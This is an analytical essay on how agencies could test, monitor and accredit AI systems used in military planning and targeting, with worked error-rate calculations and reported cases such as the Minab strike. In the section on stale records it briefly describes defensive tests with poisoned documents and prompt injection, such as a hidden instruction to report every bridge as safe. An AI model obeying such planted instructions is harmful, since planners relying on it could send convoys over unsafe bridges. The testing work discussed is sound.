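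| It copes with stale, conflicting and planted records | Spot checks | Tests with superseded rules and contradictory files | The same tests, plus new imagery of a sample of listed sites |
| It declines when the evidence is too thin | Test questions that have no answer | Measured rates of wrong answers and needless refusals | The same, with every doubtful site going to an analyst |
| The version in use is the version that passed | Supplier announces changes | Automatic retest after each change | No change takes effect before a retest |
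| Somebody will notice errors and stop the system | Users report them | Monthly sample, with a set number of errors that triggers a pause | Investigation of every error and near miss, with use suspended meanwhile |

Published research offers little help with the right-hand column. *Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts* (Oh, Chin and colleagues, 2026) classified 54,628 AI papers from 2021 to 2025. Only 16.8% addressed trustworthiness, reliability or security. None dealt substantively with mission assurance, which the survey defines as ensuring that systems using AI keep performing essential functions under adverse conditions. The true number may not be exactly zero, because software did part of the screening and "substantively" leaves room for judgement.

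### How errors combine across premises

An agency that tests each premise separately can give a poor system good marks. Suppose a statement's source exists 99% of the time, supports the statement 95% of the time and is current 97% of the time. If the three are independent, about 91% of statements pass all three tests (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.912). An answer with ten such statements has about a 40% chance of all ten passing (0.912¹⁰).

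The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, both within a statement and between the statements in an answer. The first assumption hardly matters, because the share of statements that pass all three tests must lie between 91% and 95% however the faults overlap. The second matters a great deal, because the share of answers free of faults would range from 12% if no two faulty statements ever occurred in the same answer to 91% if faulty statements always occurred together.

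In a likely intermediate case, all ten statements come from one survey, so they are current or out of date together. The share of faultless answers then rises from 40% to 0.97 × (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 53%. The average number of faulty statements per answer stays the same, but the faults are concentrated in fewer answers, and every statement in an answer based on an old survey may be wrong.

Not every fault changes a decision. If only three of the ten statements matter to the planner, all three pass in 76% of answers under the original assumption, so about one answer in four still has a fault in a statement that matters. These rates don't cover omitted evidence or faulty reasoning. An agency should therefore sample whole answers and record how often everything the decision depends on is right, instead of multiplying separate scores.

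### Testing the task against people

To test whether planners send convoys over safe bridges, which a citation score can't show, the headquarters could have engineers establish the right answer for each of 300 past crossings. One group of planners would work from the files as before, and another would use the system. Testers would also record the system's answers without human review, since review can make results worse as well as better. The engineers would mark all the answers without knowing where they came from, and count approvals of unsafe bridges separately from needless detours.

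The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted agencies to set standards for how well machines should perform compared with humans. That comparison is also the right response to the objection that people make terrible mistakes too. Albergotti (2026) raises this objection about the Minab strike in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

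He may be right, but his argument is a prediction that the Pentagon can test. Testers could give analysts a list of sites, some of which have changed use since the last update, and count how many changes the analysts find with and without the software. Good results from real operations would also help, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven's targeting reduced harm or became more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that the software did harm, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

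Test scores for one component are not enough to justify relying on a whole system. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Defense Department figure of roughly 60% for Maven's accuracy in identifying objects. A commander would also need to know how accurate analysts are on the same images, with and without Maven. Even perfect accuracy in identifying objects wouldn't establish that a building is still used as a barracks.

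Such trials cost money. If a planner in each group spends half an hour on each of the 300 crossings, and an engineer spends an hour settling each one, the trial takes about 600 hours. If the system saves 20 minutes a question and planners ask 100 questions a day, it will save that much time in 18 working days, and other headquarters with similar routes can use the results. For a question that comes up twice a year, the trial would take more time than the system could ever save, and the headquarters should keep asking an engineer.

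Performance tests can rule out a bad system for nominating strike targets, but a trial of any practical size is too small to show that errors are rare enough. At the Iran war's opening pace of more than 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about one wrong target a day, and testers would need some 3,000 cases without an error to support a claim that the rate is even that low. The rest of the evidence has to come from checks on each target and from a design that leaves less room for error.

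### Stale records and the right to decline

Testing only on tidy records will make any system look more reliable than it is. Testers should include questions for which the library holds an old survey and a new one, only the old one, or two current surveys that disagree. They can then count how often the system gives the current figure, the old figure with a warning, and the old figure without one. The Cipher Brief also recommends tests with poisoned documents and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a document, such as an instruction to report every bridge as safe.

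These tests use only what is in the library, and at Minab the correct information was outside the target database. For serious uses, somebody therefore has to check a random sample of entries against actual conditions, for example by sending an engineer to the bridge or ordering new satellite images of the site. The agency also learns how accurate its records are, which helps staff who use them without AI.

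When the records don't settle a question, the system should decline to answer it. Testers can measure how often it declines questions that the records can't settle and how often it declines ones that they can. They need both rates, because a system that declines 95 of 100 unanswerable questions may also decline 150 of 500 answerable ones.

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the harm of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −L, and declining is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

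- For a summary, L might be 1, and the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure.
- For a benefits decision, L might be 9, and the threshold is 90%.
- For a strike nomination, L might be 999 or far more, and the threshold is at least 99.9%.

The rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. Testers can check whether answers marked 90% confident are right nine times in ten, and do the same at other confidence levels. Few tests are large enough to check a claim of 99.9% confidence, which is another reason to send doubtful sites to an analyst.

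The Defense Department's new contract language calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A supplier could comply by attaching the same caution to every answer, which would not help a planner decide which answers to doubt.

### Retesting and monitoring

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, search settings and data tested. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. For a system that cites documents, a change of data can matter as much as a change of model. For example, the search could miss the conditions in a new survey that puts them in a separate annex.

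The headquarters can retest the system overnight after every change, using several hundred questions with known answers. It needs to repeat the trial with planners only if the scores shift or the use changes. It should replace some of the questions regularly and keep them all from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to them.

Monitoring needs a stopping rule that officials set in advance. Suppose a benefits office accepts serious errors in 0.5% of decisions and checks a random 200 decisions each month. At that rate, it should find about one error a month. If it pauses the system whenever it finds four or more, it will pause needlessly in about 2% of months. If the true rate rises to 3%, the office has an 85% chance of pausing the system in the first month.

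Some defence projects may have no arrangement for continuous monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. Six of the ten teams had identified risks in operational use, which is partly a good sign because it shows they had looked for them.

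Suppliers also have to respond to what monitoring finds. The new defence contract language gives them 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that seems to breach the requirements. A headquarters that has just found a wrong bridge rating can't wait three weeks, so it needs the power to switch off the tool on its own. A Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. But the bill is not law, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes it as mainly about espionage, theft and tampering.

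### Designs that need less trust in generated text

A system needs less testing when the model writes less of the answer. With verbatim quotation, the model only chooses a passage, and ordinary software copies it from the document to the screen, so a 50 in the bridge survey can't become a 70. The model can still choose the row for another bridge of the same name or leave out the footnote about walking pace, and the survey itself may be outdated. Quotation also can't supply an assessment that no document contains, which is often what a commander wants.

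If the rating is in a database, the model can turn the planner's question into a query, and software can display the result without the model retyping it. A wrong query returns a correct answer to a different question, and that answer looks just as official. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing and testing the query themselves, so that the model fills in only the bridge's identifier. This design still depends on accurate records. At Minab, a correct query to the target database would have returned "naval facility". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database, so the query would not have reached them.

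Ordinary code is the right tool for arithmetic. A short program can convert short tons to tonnes, add the weights of tractor, trailer and load, and compare the total with the rating. It gives the same result every time, and testers can try it on weights just above and below the limit. But it won't account for anything its programmer left out, such as the approach road, and it will approve the crossing if someone types 26 tonnes instead of 62. If the model writes new code for each question, the calculation is again generated text. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* lists logical errors and subtle bugs among the things defence reviewers must look for in such code, and nobody can complete that review in the seconds before an answer appears.

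A second source can reveal an error in the record itself, which the other three designs would repeat. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, and those listings did not draw on the American database. The benefit shrinks quickly if the sources share causes of error. Suppose each of two sources is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If a tenth of each source's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a shared inspection report, both are wrong in about 0.7% of cases. A second source also takes time to find and may not exist for a minor bridge, and someone has to decide which source is right when the two disagree.

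The headquarters could combine all four. Software would fetch the rating with a tested query, show the survey's row and footnotes word for word, compute the margin, and request a recent patrol report on the bridge. The model would interpret the planner's question and arrange the results. Planners could no longer ask anything they like, so the combination suits questions that recur often enough to justify building it.

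### Accreditation and speed

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, favours a similar division of labour. He or she accepts that general models might coordinate a workflow but wants specialised agents, or preferably tested functions, to do the work. Testers would measure a model's accuracy statistically under the conditions of a particular mission and accredit it for that use, instead of declaring it safe for government in general.

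The former official also argues that safety and performance do not conflict, because the most accurate model best protects its user. That is true of the model, but people may check an accurate system less, so its remaining errors are more likely to get through. The trial with planners would measure both effects.

Accreditation may not show that a model is accurate enough for a particular use. In its pilot for imagery models, NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of the methods and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures. A model could pass because its developers tested it properly, even if its accuracy in a given region was too low for targeting. Accrediting every use of a chatbot with 2 million users is also impractical, but an agency that grades its uses can accredit only the mission-critical ones.

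The AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 makes the clearest case for fast fielding. In it, the Department of War (2026) states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

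Delay does have a downside. If a new model would reduce serious errors from 4% to 2%, and staff make 1,000 decisions a month with the old one, then over a three-month test they will make about 60 serious errors that the new model would have prevented. The strategy also calls for giving systems to operators, collecting feedback within days and measuring the effect on missions, which could produce evidence that no laboratory test would.

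But until someone tests the new model on the task, the drop from 4% to 2% is a guess. Learning from use works only when errors come to light and people can correct them, which is largely true of the briefing summary and partly true of the benefits decision. With a strike nomination, an error may come to light only after a school has been destroyed. Thirty days is enough for an overnight retest and, for most uses, a small trial. For the few irreversible uses, the headquarters can keep the old version until the new one has passed.

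Testing can also start sooner. GAO has recommended that the department involve testers in its acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and gather users' views throughout. The department's earlier policy presented assurance as a way to speed adoption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2022 plan in which trust does this by overcoming hesitancy, and NGA listed faster adoption among the benefits of accreditation.

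### Who would do the testing

The strictest tests need people who don't answer to the programme they are testing, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Its independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 and 30 a month later, after Hegseth ordered cuts, though the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight, and that remaining staff had to cover programmes outside their expertise.

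*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. The office has also removed all its public reports from its website. It mainly oversees weapons programmes, so the cuts don't show that anyone has skipped a test of a chatbot, but they make it less clear who would run an independent trial of a system that nominates targets. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026).

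Secrecy is a reason to restrict who sees the results, but not to do without outside testers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers can come from another government body, a university or a private company, provided they hold or can obtain the right security clearance. A defence ministry could similarly use cleared testers from another service or an ally. They would also need secure workspace. GAO found that a loss of such space had made it harder for the Pentagon's testing office to oversee classified programmes.
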